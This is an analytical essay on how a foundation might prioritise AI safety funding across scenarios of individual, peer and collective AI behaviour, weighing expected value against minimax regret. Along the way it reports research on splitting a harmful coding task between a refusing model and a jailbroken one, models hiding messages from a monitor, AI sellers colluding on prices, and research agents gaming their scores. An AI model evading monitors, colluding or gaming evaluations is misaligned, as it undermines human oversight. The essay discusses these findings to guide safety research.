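Testing models separately can also miss what they can do in combination. Hammond and his co-authors describe a study in which Jones and colleagues tried to produce code with security holes. They used a capable model that refused harmful requests and a weaker one whose safeguards they had broken. Either model alone succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time. When the researchers split the task and gave each model the parts it could do and would not refuse, they succeeded 43 per cent of the time. An evaluator who had tested the models only separately would have underestimated this success rate more than tenfold. People combined the models here, so the study is not evidence that AIs will coordinate.

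Single-system work helps least in the collective scenario, where the group may pursue a goal that none of its members has. Using one AI to check another also assumes that the two will not collude. Some single-system work would still help. For example, a developer that can reliably stop one agent has part of what it needs to stop a thousand, although it would also have to track every task those agents had delegated to others.

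Some single-system work could backfire in any scenario. The Singapore Consensus warns that methods for overseeing very capable AIs are useful for more than safety. A developer can also use them to build systems whose abilities go beyond what people can reliably monitor.

### When single-system work becomes cheap

AIs can now do some of this research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten faults, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about half an hour, and received a score from a separate evaluator. It then shared the result with the other four and tried again.

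The score for each benchmark (a standard test) was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect, would have closed half the gap. The score for each fault was the geometric mean of three to five benchmark results, so a method that did very well on two and achieved nothing on a third scored zero. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

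The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26 per cent for sycophancy to 96 per cent for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how success is measured). For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and his co-authors also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. On all seven of the ten faults that the researchers covered, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents had an advantage because they kept the best of roughly 150 attempts for each fault, while the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 for a human. An earlier Anthropic study, which also counted the cost of training models, put the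 figure for an automated researcher at about $22 an hour.

Five agents running for 48 hours at $4 an hour cost $960, plus the cost of the computers used for training. A company that can reduce a fault for a sum like this will probably do so without a foundation's help. A grant adds little if someone else would have paid for the work anyway, even though cheaper research lets the grant buy more of it. Once researchers have dealt with the failures that are easy to measure, further money has to go to harder ones.

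The harder problems include failures that have no benchmark because they are new, rare or too minor in weaker models for anyone to have built one. Chen and colleagues note that automated researchers then have nothing to optimise. A foundation should therefore be less willing to fund work on reducing sycophancy, and more willing to fund work on measuring what nobody can yet measure. Each good new benchmark would give the automated researchers another problem to work on.

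This is also a reason to fund benchmarks for groups of AIs. All ten faults in the study were in single models, and none involved conflict or collusion between AIs. If somebody built a sound test for collusion, automated researchers might make safety work on interactions between AIs cheaper too.

Research by AI agents still needs checking, even when it is cheap. The experimenters caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a lucky score. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis and colleagues (2026) argue that automating research whose results are hard for people to judge could convince developers that a dangerous AI is safe, even if the AIs doing the research are not trying to sabotage it. Research agents share weights, training and data, so they will tend to make similar mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues explain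 that someone who treats a hundred of their results as independent evidence will be overconfident, even if no individual piece of evidence is wrong.

Automation therefore lowers the value of funding more work on well-measured faults, but it lowers the value of single-system work as a whole much less. The main remaining expense is deciding what to measure and whether to believe the results.

### Interaction work

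Interaction work aims to make dealings between AIs go well by testing several agents together, giving agents identities that others can verify, and designing rules for bargaining. Frontier models need help with this. Hammond and colleagues report that when Piatti and colleagues had 15 language models manage shared fisheries, pastures and pollution limits in 2024, even the best model kept the resource from collapsing only 54 per cent of the time. The Singapore Consensus says that developers still do not train these models to deal with competitors or adversaries, and that nobody has yet adapted the methods that work for simpler AIs.

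Much of the work consists of giving agents reasons to trust one another. A verified identity lets an agent build a reputation, and a deposit gives it something to lose by cheating. AIs may also be able to keep promises that people cannot. For example, a company considering buying another wants to see its accounts, but the seller fears that the buyer will use what it learns even if the deal falls through. An AI could inspect the accounts, report only whether the price is fair, and be bound to erase everything else, whereas a human accountant cannot forget on request.

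All this assumes that the AIs have separate goals and deal with one another often enough for the rules to matter. AIs that act as individuals would have little use for bargaining rules. Tests would still be useful for revealing accidental crowding, like the flood of job requests that Anthropic's agents produced, and verified identities would help people trace harm to an agent's owner.

Bargaining rules would achieve little within a collective, because its members already want the same thing, but they would still apply if the collective had to trade with outsiders. Penalties might not deter a member if the group is willing to sacrifice it. Identities and records would be more useful, because investigators could use them to find out which agents had been working together.

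Like binding deals, training AIs to cooperate is a form of interaction work that could backfire, because it may make peers better at colluding as well as at avoiding conflict. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe and colleagues (2020) warned that skill at cooperation can harm whoever is left out, and that research on it may also improve AIs' ability to deceive and coerce. They considered it an open question whether a particular advance does more good than harm.

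*CoopEval* (Tewolde et al., 2026) studies mechanisms that sustain cooperation between AI agents, and it recommends caution in using its results because the agents might cooperate at other people's expense. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the communication and coordination that let agents combine their abilities also create opportunities for collusion.

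Binding promises could also make extortion more effective. Hammond et al. give the example of ransomware, where a criminal locks a victim's files and demands payment. Victims have more reason to pay if the criminal can prove that payment will restore the files. An AI that can bind itself to keep a bargain may also be able to bind itself to carry out a threat.

These dangers are greater for training AIs to cooperate, which gives them an ability they could use against us, than for testing them together, which mostly gives people information. A funder worried about backfire could support the tests and the identity systems but not the training. She would give up some protection against conflict between peers, since information about a conflict does not prevent it.

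### Group-level work

Overseers of a large population of agents need to notice what the agents are doing together and be able to stop it. Tomašev and colleagues propose that overseers map which agents deal with each other, then look for stable, densely connected groups and for tasks that a group can do routinely but no member can do alone. If activity passed some danger level, automatic controls would make transactions more expensive, slow down particular agents or, in the worst case, pause everything inessential. Agents could learn to stay just below a fixed limit, so the overseers would keep some of their measures secret, as financial auditors do.

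Another approach is to prevent dangerous groups from forming. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that price-fixing among AI sellers weakened as their number grew. Three agents that gave weight to future profits raised prices by 36 per cent, four by 11 per cent and five by 3 per cent. Giving the sellers different information also weakened collusion, and pairing language models with a different kind of learning algorithm ended sustained collusion. A regulator might therefore limit how many competitors in a market can use the same model. However, these sellers were rivals whose collusion depended on mutual restraint, so diversity might do less against AIs that already share a goal.

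Group-level safety work assumes that AIs behave jointly, that this behaviour leaves visible traces, and that somebody can act on the whole group in time. If AIs act as individuals, there is no joint behaviour, so group-level monitoring would detect little except many copies making the same mistake at once. It would detect more if AIs act as peers, because price-fixing rings and chain reactions of failures can show up in records of their dealings.

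In the collective scenario, this work addresses the main danger directly, although signs of coordination may be hard to detect. Hammond and his co-authors describe an experiment by Motwani and colleagues in which one model hid a message for another in ordinary-looking text while an equally capable model monitored them. GPT-4 succeeded undetected 26 per cent of the time and GPT-3.5 18 per cent, though neither had been trained to do this. Members of a collective might not need messages at all if they can predict one another.

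In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no case in which advanced AI agents had shown agency as a group, and they called discussion of the subject necessarily quite speculative. The thousand agents that later proved Fermat's Last Theorem are arguably such a case, but they were doing what people had asked, so researchers still have no dangerous example to test their detectors on.

If group-level work succeeds, it creates a new target, because somebody has to run the central register of agents and hold the power to pause them. Tomašev and his co-authors warn that powerful people, or the AIs themselves, could take over this system and then disable it or use it as a weapon. A collective that controlled the register could cut off any agent that reported on it. Dividing control among several independent bodies would reduce this danger, but they might be slow to agree in an emergency.

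### General resilience

Resilience work limits the damage after something has gone wrong. A hospital that can run on paper for a week will cope better with a computer failure, whether the cause was one faulty AI, a fight between two companies' agents or a coordinated attack. The Singapore Consensus lists faster repair of software flaws, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and sharing of AI incident reports, much as competing aircraft makers share accident data. It also calls for making institutions better at recovering from disruption.

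The work requires no view about whether AIs coordinate, but it assumes the damage will be limited and slow enough for people to respond. If a failure is sudden and irreversible, better incident reports will not help. A single AI's failure is likely to hit one company or service, and others can send help, but a collective could strike many at once, including those that would have helped. Defenders will also increasingly rely on AI to find and repair weaknesses, and in the collective scenario their AIs might belong to the group they are defending against.

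Resilience work can also backfire, although less obviously than cooperation training. A tool that finds software flaws for owners to repair will also find them for an attacker who obtains it. The risk is smaller when the owners get the tool first and can make repairs quickly, so a funder would want to pay for the repairs as well as the search.

### The invented payoffs

The following payoffs are invented for illustration. Each is the number of points of risk reduction the foundation would get by spending its whole budget on one investment. A point represents the same reduction in harm in every scenario.

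| Investment | Individuals | Peers | Collective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single-system work | 90 | 40 | 20 |
| Interaction work | 30 | 80 | 40 |
| Group-level work | 10 | 50 | 80 |
| General resilience | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Three of the investments do best in the scenario they are designed for. Single-system work scores 90 if AIs act separately, the highest number in the table, because its methods are the most mature and a developer that makes its model safe has then removed most of the problem. Its value falls as more of the danger comes from what AIs do together. A board that expects companies to fix the well-measured faults cheaply on their own should enter a number below 90.

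Interaction work is most useful among peers. It scores slightly higher against a collective than against individuals because identities and records can help expose a group, while AIs acting as individuals seldom deal with one another. Group-level work is least useful against individuals and most useful against a collective, where there is more joint behaviour to detect. It scores 80 rather than 90 in the collective scenario because the methods are new and a capable group might evade them.

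Among peers, group-level work scores only 10 points higher than single-system work, because monitors can catch collusion that tests of separate agents would miss. Someone who thinks well-trained agents would refuse to collude could reasonably reverse the order. General resilience has the same payoff in every scenario, on the assumption that it helps whatever the cause of the failure, but 50 may be too high for the collective scenario if a collective could strike everywhere at once.

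These arguments support the order of the numbers but not their sizes. The research does not show that single-system work is worth 90 points against individuals rather than 60, or that it is exactly twice as useful among peers as against a collective. Its results, such as the share of a benchmark gap that a method closes, do not convert into points of risk reduction.

All twelve payoffs are positive, on the assumption that each investment does more good than harm even where part of it backfires. A board member who expects most of the interaction budget to go on training AIs to cooperate, and fears that this would mainly strengthen a collective, could reasonably replace the 40 with a negative number. The table also leaves out the effects of the investments on one another. For example, rules for trade between agents will work better if each agent can resist manipulation.

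## Ranking safety work by expected value

To rank the four investments by expected value, the board first gives each scenario a probability. It then multiplies an investment's payoff in each scenario by that scenario's probability and adds up the results:

expected value = *p*(individuals) × payoff among individuals + *p*(peers) × payoff among peers + *p*(collective) × payoff against a collective.

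The three probabilities must add up to one. Suppose a forecaster gives the individuals scenario a probability of 0.5, the peers scenario 0.3 and the collective scenario 0.2. On the invented payoffs, single-system work is then worth

0.5 × 90 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.2 × 20 = 61 points.

The work will deliver 90, 40 or 20 points, and 61 is the average of those results weighted by her odds.

### The case for averaging

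Ranking by expected value takes into account how likely the board thinks each scenario is. A member with good evidence that a collective is unlikely can lower the probability assigned to that scenario. Under Wald's rule or minimax regret, the same evidence would make no difference unless it ruled the scenario out.

The formula also counts gains and losses in proportion to their size and likelihood. A 10 per cent chance of 80 points counts as much as 8 points for certain, so a scenario gets no extra weight for being frightening.

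Over many independent choices, the option with the highest expected value does best on average. Suppose the forecaster's odds are right and she faces the same choice in a hundred unrelated fields. General resilience would give her 5,000 points in total. Single-system work would give her about 6,100, and almost never less than 5,000, because good and bad results would largely cancel out.

However, the arrival of advanced AI may be a single event. The forecaster's own odds imply an even chance that the individuals scenario does not occur and that single-system work does worse than resilience. She can't reduce this risk by funding a hundred single-system projects, because the same scenario will apply to all of them.

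Leonard Savage, who proposed minimax regret, also gave an argument for expected value that does not rely on repetition. In 1954 he proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if she assigned probabilities and maximised expected utility. One condition is that if she would prefer interaction work to resilience after learning that a collective was coming, and also after learning that one wasn't, she should prefer it before she finds out.

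In Savage's theorem, the person maximises average utility, where utility is her own measure of how good each result is. A board that cared more about the first 20 points of risk reduction than the next 20 would therefore have to convert points into utility before averaging. The theorem also puts hardly any limit on which probabilities she should hold, and in the foundation's case the answer depends on those probabilities.

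### Three forecasters and three decisions

Suppose three forecasters on the board accept all twelve payoffs but assign different odds to the three scenarios. These odds, like the payoffs, are invented for illustration. Each forecaster in the table is named after the scenario she thinks most likely, and her odds are in the order individuals, peers, collective.

| Investment | Individuals forecaster (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | Peers forecaster (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) | Collective forecaster (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | Equal odds |
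| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single-system work | **61** | 44 | 40 | 50 |
| Interaction work | 47 | **58** | 50 | 50 |
| Group-level work | 36 | 51 | **57** | 46.7 |
| General resilience | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Each forecaster funds something different, although none gives any scenario more than a 50 per cent chance. The peers forecaster and the collective forecaster agree on the probability of the individuals scenario and differ only on which of the other two is more likely. When the individuals scenario has a probability of 0.2, the choice of investment changes at the point where the other two are equally likely.

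None of the three forecasters ranks resilience first. It has the highest expected value for only about 1.5 per cent of all possible odds, those close to an even split or with individuals and a collective both likely, and its lead is always less than 1.5 points. Resilience is worth 50 points, and almost any opinion about the scenarios gives one of the specialised investments a higher score. This result depends on the invented payoffs. If resilience were worth 60 points, two of the three forecasters would choose it.

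Treating the three scenarios as equally likely would hardly help a board that could not agree on their probabilities, because three options would tie at 50 points, with group-level work slightly behind at 46.7. The ranking would also depend on how the scenarios were divided. Suppose the peers scenario were split into peers who mostly trade and peers who mostly collude, with the same payoffs in both. Each of the four scenarios would then have a probability of one quarter, so the two peers scenarios together would have a probability of one half, and interaction work would win with 57.5 points.

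### The value of the next dollar

Funders seldom fill in a table like this. Many philanthropic funders, including Coefficient Giving, compare problems by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem, tractability is how much of it extra effort would solve, and neglectedness is how few resources it already receives. With suitable units, the three multiply to give the good that an extra dollar does:

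The good done per extra dollar equals (good done / share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved / percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources / extra dollar).

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the world spends $200 million a year on single-system work and $20 million on interaction work. A $10 million grant would increase the single-system budget by 5 per cent or the interaction budget by 50 per cent. If the two problems are equally important, and a 1 per cent increase in funding solves the same share of either, the grant would do ten times as much good in interaction work.

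The odds of each scenario affect how important a problem is. A problem that arises only among peers, for example, becomes less important as peers become less likely. Tractability is harder to judge, particularly in an immature field. The payoffs in the foundation's table already include neglectedness, because they describe what its own budget would add, so the board should not count it again by giving group-level work a bonus for having few other funders.

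Neglectedness matters because of diminishing returns. The first grants in a field usually go to the most promising projects and the best available researchers, and later grants go to what is left. A funder who maximises expected value therefore spends on the best investment only until the next dollar would do more good elsewhere. If returns didn't diminish, she would put the whole budget into the best investment, or divide it in any way among those that tied.

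For example, suppose spending half the budget on an investment yields 70 per cent of its full payoff, and spending the other half on it yields the remaining 30 per cent. The individuals forecaster gets 42.7 expected points from spending the first half on single-system work. Spending the second half there too would add 18.3 points, but spending it on resilience would add 35. She therefore splits the money and gets 77.7 points instead of 61.

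Diminishing returns also bring the forecasters' preferred budgets closer together. The peers forecaster would now divide the budget equally between interaction and group-level work. The collective forecaster would put half into group-level work and be equally happy to spend the rest on interaction work or resilience, so she could accept the same division even though she gives different odds. The individuals forecaster would still prefer a different budget.

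### Where the odds could come from

The board has no past arrivals of advanced AI to count. It could look at similar cases instead, but the answer would depend heavily on which ones it chose. Ants in a colony act almost as one, firms in a market bargain as peers, and adult tigers mostly live alone. Experiments on current models do not clearly favor one of these comparisons, because models differ so much in how often they cooperate.

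Prediction markets and forecasting tournaments work best on questions that people can settle soon and without dispute. They are poorly suited to predicting which pattern of behaviour will account for most of the danger from the most capable AIs, because people might still disagree about the answer years afterwards. Forecasters can build a track record on smaller questions, such as whether a major developer will train its agents to negotiate with another company's agents, but the board would still have to work out what the answers implied about the scenarios.

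Breaking the question into parts is more promising. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AIs coordinate and whether they share goals. Suppose a board member thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that AIs will coordinate and, if they do, a 40 per cent chance that they will share goals. Leaving aside AIs that care about one another without coordinating, she gets probabilities of 0.3 for individuals, 0.42 for peers and 0.28 for a collective. Interaction work then scores highest, with 53.8 points. If she raises the chance of shared goals to 60 per cent, group-level work narrowly scores highest, with 50.6. Both probabilities are still judgements, but the board can now see which one it disagrees about and look for evidence on it.

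### Picking the best of many noisy estimates

Even if the board agreed on the odds, its estimates of what each project would achieve would contain errors. The project with the highest estimate tends to be one that the board has overestimated, so it will tend to achieve less than expected. In *The optimizer's curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) found that this shortfall can be substantial, and they suggest it may be one reason decision-makers are sceptical of the analyses they receive.

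The optimizer's curse arises even when the estimates are unbiased. In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero. An analyst estimates each one separately, with errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of one. The highest of her three estimates will be 0.85 on average, so whoever picks that option should expect it to fall short of its estimate by 0.85.

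The effect grows with the number of options. If all four of the foundation's investments were really worth 50 points and the estimates had independent errors with a standard deviation of 10, the highest estimate would be about 60 on average, which is close to the winning scores in the forecasters' table. With a hundred equally good proposals, the highest estimate would be about 75 on average.

These are bad cases because only luck can separate equally good options, whereas an option that is much better than the rest will usually win on merit. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) replaced some faulty simulation results but confirmed that the disappointment shrinks as the true values get further apart. How much the curse matters to a funder therefore depends on whether reviewers can reliably tell good safety proposals from bad ones.

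### How well people and models rank safety proposals

The most direct evidence comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which introduces a benchmark for testing whether AI models can judge safety research proposals. Building the benchmark required measuring how much human researchers agree. The team had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals and recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing it with a partner.

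At first, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better 53 per cent of the time, barely above chance. Discussion alone did not help, and agreement afterwards was 49 per cent. It rose to 68 per cent when Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements that researchers felt strongly confident about after discussion. The final benchmark also requires a gap of at least two points between the scores. It has 92 pairs of proposals, with an estimated agreement of 77 per cent.

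The 77 per cent figure is probably too optimistic for grant-making, because a funder also has to decide about the unclear cases, though mistakes about nearly equal proposals do little harm. A commenter on the LessWrong announcement of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. A foundation can spend much longer on each application. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of accuracy, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which reduced risk, and ten researchers could all share a mistaken view.

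Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17 per cent of cases, one of them had misread the proposal, which more time would fix. The largest category, at 23 per cent, was different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would generalise or how future AIs would behave. Another 21 per cent came from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently. Expected-value estimates depend on the same kinds of expectations and weightings, and comparing whole fields across three scenarios should be harder than judging individual proposals, as these researchers did.

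The board cannot yet rely on a model to rank proposals. The models that Baig and colleagues tested matched the experts' preferences between 41 and 60 per cent of the time, and only the best, Claude Fable 5, did better than chance. Some models changed their estimated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when they saw the same two proposals in the opposite order. Fable 5 improved from 48 to 60 per cent when it reasoned for longer, and Baig and colleagues think that future models could close the gap. The test used only 92 pairs, so small differences between models mean little. But skill at other tasks does not seem to be enough, since Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the best models on general tests of AI agents. A model judging a proposal also has no score to improve, unlike the automated researchers that worked on known faults.

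### Defending expected value with poor inputs

Defenders of expected value can accept all of this and reply that refusing to state odds does not get rid of them. On the invented payoffs, putting the whole budget into single-system work is best only if the individuals scenario has a probability of at least one third. A board that does this while believing the probability is lower is making a mistake by its own standards, and writing the odds down would help it notice. This seems right, but the board's choice is consistent with a wide range of odds, so it does not show which probabilities the board holds or whether it has any good reason for them.

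Rough odds may also be good enough. The individuals forecaster should favour single-system work over interaction work until her probability for individuals falls from 50 to about 35 per cent, assuming peers stay one and a half times as likely as a collective. If everyone on the board puts that probability at 40 per cent or higher, they don't need to agree on the exact number. The board can test payoffs the same way. The peers forecaster prefers interaction work to group-level work by seven points, assuming interaction work is worth 40 points against a collective. If she thinks it is worth less than about 17, she should switch to group-level work. Someone who worries that cooperation training would strengthen a collective might well put the value that low, and the board would then do better to examine that worry than to refine its odds.

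For the optimizer's curse, Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian methods, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". The analyst starts with a prior, which is her view of what projects of this kind usually achieve, and moves each estimate towards it. In the simplest case,

adjusted estimate = prior average + *w* × (estimate − prior average),

where *w* is the variance of true values among such projects divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors. If the estimates are very noisy, *w* is close to zero and the adjusted estimate stays near the prior.

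When every estimate is equally noisy and has the same prior, this adjustment lowers the winner's score but doesn't change the ranking. The ranking can change when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose projects average 50 points, with a standard deviation of 10. A group-level project has an estimate of 65 with a standard error of 20, and a single-system project has an estimate of 60 with a standard error of 10. The group-level project's *w* is 100 / (100 + 400), or 0.2, so its adjusted estimate is 53. The single-system project's *w* is 0.5, so its adjusted estimate is 55, which puts it first.

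The analyst still needs a prior. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, Smith and Winkler used a hierarchical analysis, which can estimate the prior from the full set of options. A foundation with hundreds of past grants and some measure of their results could estimate a prior for projects within a field in the same way. If its reviewers agreed as rarely as the researchers in TASTE did at first, the foundation would have to shrink their scores so heavily that most proposals looked about equally good.

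There are no past AI transitions from which to estimate a prior for the scenario odds. If the forecasters expressed their doubts by moving halfway towards equal odds, each would still choose the same investment, so the three would still disagree about where the money should go. But the collective forecaster's lead for group-level work would fall from seven points to less than two.

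## Ranking safety work by regret

The three forecasters fund different work because they hold different odds, so the board might prefer a rule that doesn't need odds. Under minimax regret, it first works out the regret of each investment in each scenario:

regret = best payoff available in the scenario − payoff of the investment.

In this invented example, the best option scores 90 points if AIs act as individuals and 80 in each of the other two scenarios. Interaction work scores 30 if AIs act as individuals, so its regret in that scenario is 90 − 30 = 60.

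| Investment | Individuals | Peers | Collective | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single-system work | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Interaction work | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| Group-level work | 80 | 30 | 0 | 80 |
| General resilience | 40 | 30 | 30 | **40** |

The board then funds general resilience, because its largest regret is the smallest of the four investments. Whichever scenario occurs, the foundation will end up within 40 points of what it could have achieved had it known the scenario in advance. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, treats regret as a measure of how much worse a decision turns out because the decision-maker did not know the true state of the world.

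Counting only the largest regret can lead to strange choices. Suppose resilience were worth 31 points in every scenario instead of 50. Its largest regret would be 59, just below the 60 of single-system and interaction work, so the board would still fund it. But interaction work is worth 30 points among individuals, 80 among peers and 40 against a collective. By choosing resilience over interaction work, the board would give up 49 points among peers and 9 against a collective to gain one point among individuals.

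### Maximin and satisficing

Wald's maximin rule ranks options by their worst payoff, which is 20 for single-system work, 30 for interaction work, 10 for group-level work and 50 for resilience, so resilience ranks first again. Maximin and minimax regret always agree when the best available payoff is the same in every scenario, and here the best payoffs are nearly the same.

The two rules can favour different options when one scenario is bad whatever the board does. Suppose the board scored the state of the world instead of the risk reduction it had bought, and took 90 points off every payoff in the collective scenario for harm that no grant could prevent. The payoffs there would be −70 for single-system work, −50 for interaction work, −10 for group-level work and −40 for resilience. All four are lower than any payoff in the other two scenarios, so maximin would now depend only on the collective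 scenario and favour group-level work. The regrets would stay the same, because the best payoff in the collective scenario would also fall by 90 points.

Puppe and Schlag (2006) call maximin's focus on the worst scenario, however bad it is, a central objection to the rule. John Milnor derived maximin from a set of axioms in 1954. Puppe and Schlag show that his derivation still works if the ranges of possible payoffs in different scenarios overlap. If one scenario's payoffs are always the lowest, a decision-maker can ignore that scenario without breaking the axioms.

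Maximin can also make evidence useless. Manski points out that when doctors choose between two treatments after a trial, maximin disregards the trial data whatever they show, while minimax regret usually comes close to choosing the treatment that did better. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) also favours regret in a small simulation, which drew random costs between 0 and 1 for three options in two equally likely scenarios. Choosing the option with the lowest worst-case cost gave an average cost of 0.343, and minimax regret gave 0.329. Choosing the option with the lowest average cost would have given 0.325, so in this simple case minimax regret did almost as well without using the odds.

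Satisficing is less demanding than either rule. The board sets a threshold and chooses the option that meets it in the most scenarios. At a threshold of 45 points, resilience passes in all three scenarios, group-level work in two, and single-system work and interaction work in one each. At 60 points, resilience fails in all three scenarios, and each of the other options passes in one.

Resilience therefore drops from first to last once the threshold rises above 50. A threshold works well when something outside the analysis fixes it, such as a legal limit on flooding or a budget that must balance. The foundation has no such standard for AI risk, so a member who dislikes resilience could rule it out by proposing a threshold of 55. Like a ranking by equal odds, the count also depends on how the board divides the scenarios. If the board split the peers scenario in two, interaction work would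 pass twice at a threshold of 60 and win. Minimax regret doesn't have this problem, because listing the same column twice doesn't change the largest regret.

RDM studies commonly use some form of satisficing, often applying the threshold to regret instead of payoff. If the board accepts a regret of up to 40 points, resilience passes in every scenario and each of the others passes in two. At a threshold of 30 points, resilience ties with group-level work.

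### Splitting the budget

So far the board has put all its money into one investment. Suppose it can divide the budget, and that payoffs are proportional to spending. If it puts a share *s* into single-system work and the rest into resilience, its regrets are

individuals: 40 − 40*s*

peers: 30 + 10*s*

collective: 30 + 30*s*.

Each dollar moved to single-system work reduces regret if AIs act as individuals and increases it in the other two scenarios. Worst-case regret falls from 40 points to a minimum of about 34 at *s* = 1/7, where the individuals and collective lines cross.

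No other division does better, but some do equally well. One puts three sevenths into single-system work, two sevenths into group-level work and two sevenths into resilience, and its regret is about 34 in every scenario. This budget goes mostly to research on AI systems and the earlier one mostly to resilience, but the board has no reason under minimax regret to prefer either.

Unlike expected value, minimax regret gives the board a reason to split the money even when returns don't diminish, because the investments produce their largest regrets in different scenarios. This is probably the rule's most attractive feature for a board that wants to hedge.

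Diminishing returns change the ranking. As before, suppose half the budget buys 70 per cent of an investment's full payoff, and the board allocates the money in halves. It could then achieve at most 98 points if the AIs act as individuals, and 91 if they act as peers or as a collective. Splitting the budget equally between single-system and group-level work gives 70, 63 and 70 points respectively, so its largest regret is 28. Every other allocation has a largest regret of at least 42, so the equal split ranks first and resilience, which ranked first when the board had to choose a single investment, gets no money.

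However, no odds would make this split the only best choice by expected value. A board could instead put half its money into resilience and the other half into either single-system or group-level work. The average score of those two budgets is 70, 66.5 and 70 points in the three scenarios, which is at least as good as the split in each. So whatever odds a member holds, at least one of the two budgets has an expected value at least as high as the split's. To answer the claim that minimax rules are roughly the same as treating all scenarios as equally likely, Anderson and Zachary give a similar example in which no set of probabilities leads to the minimax choice.

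Reviewing projects one at a time can give a different result from reviewing them together. Suppose funding a project leads to 3 points of regret in one scenario, and skipping it leads to 4 points in another. Judged alone, the project should go ahead. With two such projects whose regrets add up, funding both could lead to 6 points of regret, funding neither could lead to 8, and funding one could lead to at most 4. A board that reviews them together would fund only one, although it would have approved each by itself.

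### When an investment backfires

Suppose cooperation training mainly strengthened a collective, so that interaction work was worth −20 points in the collective scenario instead of 40. Its regret in that scenario would then be 80 − (−20) = 100, and its largest regret would rise from 60 to 100.

Funding nothing yields zero points in every scenario and has a largest regret of 90. Interaction work yields 30 points among individuals and 80 among peers, but it would now rank below funding nothing. This ranking would be the same whether a collective was likely or almost impossible, though it may appeal to someone who thinks a safety funder must above all avoid making things worse.

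By contrast, the effect on expected value depends on the odds. For the peers forecaster, who gives the collective scenario a probability of 0.3, the value of interaction work falls from 58 points to 40, and she switches to group-level work. If she gave the training only a one-in-fifty chance of backfiring against a collective, the value would fall by less than half a point. Under minimax regret, a board that listed "a collective that exploits cooperation training" as a separate scenario would get the full regret of 100, however unlikely that scenario was.

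The board can give the safer parts of interaction work, such as tests and identity systems, their own row in the table. Otherwise it could reject useful work just because that work shares a budget line with a risky component.

### Proposals that nobody funds

Suppose a fifth team applies with a project that would score 120 points if AIs act as individuals and zero in the other two scenarios. The best available score in the individuals scenario rises from 90 to 120, so every other investment's regret in that scenario goes up by 30.

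| Investment | Individuals | Peers | Collective | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single-system work | 30 | 40 | 60 | **60** |
| Interaction work | 90 | 0 | 40 | 90 |
| Group-level work | 110 | 30 | 0 | 110 |
| General resilience | 70 | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| New project | 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The board rejects the new project but switches from resilience to single-system work. Resilience already had its largest regret in the individuals scenario, and the new project increases it. Single-system work has its largest regret in the collective scenario, which the new project doesn't affect.

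Minimax regret violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that adding an option nobody chooses should not change the choice among the others. The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954 and considered it very serious. Manski replies that Chernoff never explained why a reasonable rule must meet the condition, and that violating it matters only if it leads to worse results. He points out that when minimax regret selects a single option, that option is never dominated, meaning that no other option is at least as good in every scenario and better in at least one. The economist Amartya Sen has also argued that we can't judge a rule by such conditions without looking at the context of the decision.

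Manski's reply shows that the board is not choosing an option that is certain to score worse than another. But resilience and single-system work are both undominated, so the reply doesn't explain why the choice between them should depend on a rejected application.

The original table already had this problem. If the board compares the investments two at a time and picks the one with the lower largest regret, interaction work beats resilience (20 to 30), resilience beats group-level work (30 to 40), and group-level work beats interaction work (30 to 40), so the comparisons don't rank the three. Single-system work beats each of the other three head to head, yet resilience wins when the board compares all four at once. The board's choice therefore depends on which applications arrive in the same funding round.

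Applicants could exploit this. Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is best in some scenario, adding a suitable decoy can make it the minimax-regret choice. The single-system team could have submitted the fifth project for this reason. The interaction team could do the same with a project that scores 120 points among peers and nothing elsewhere, and the group-level team would need one that scores 140 against a collective. If all three teams submitted their decoys, resilience would win again.

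A funder can guard against this to some extent. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) sets out a weaker condition that minimax regret can meet: adding an option that is never strictly the best in any scenario cannot change the choice among the existing ones. The board therefore needs to look most closely at applications that promise the highest payoff in some scenario. It could refuse to use a project as the benchmark for the others until reviewers had confirmed that its promised payoff was realistic.

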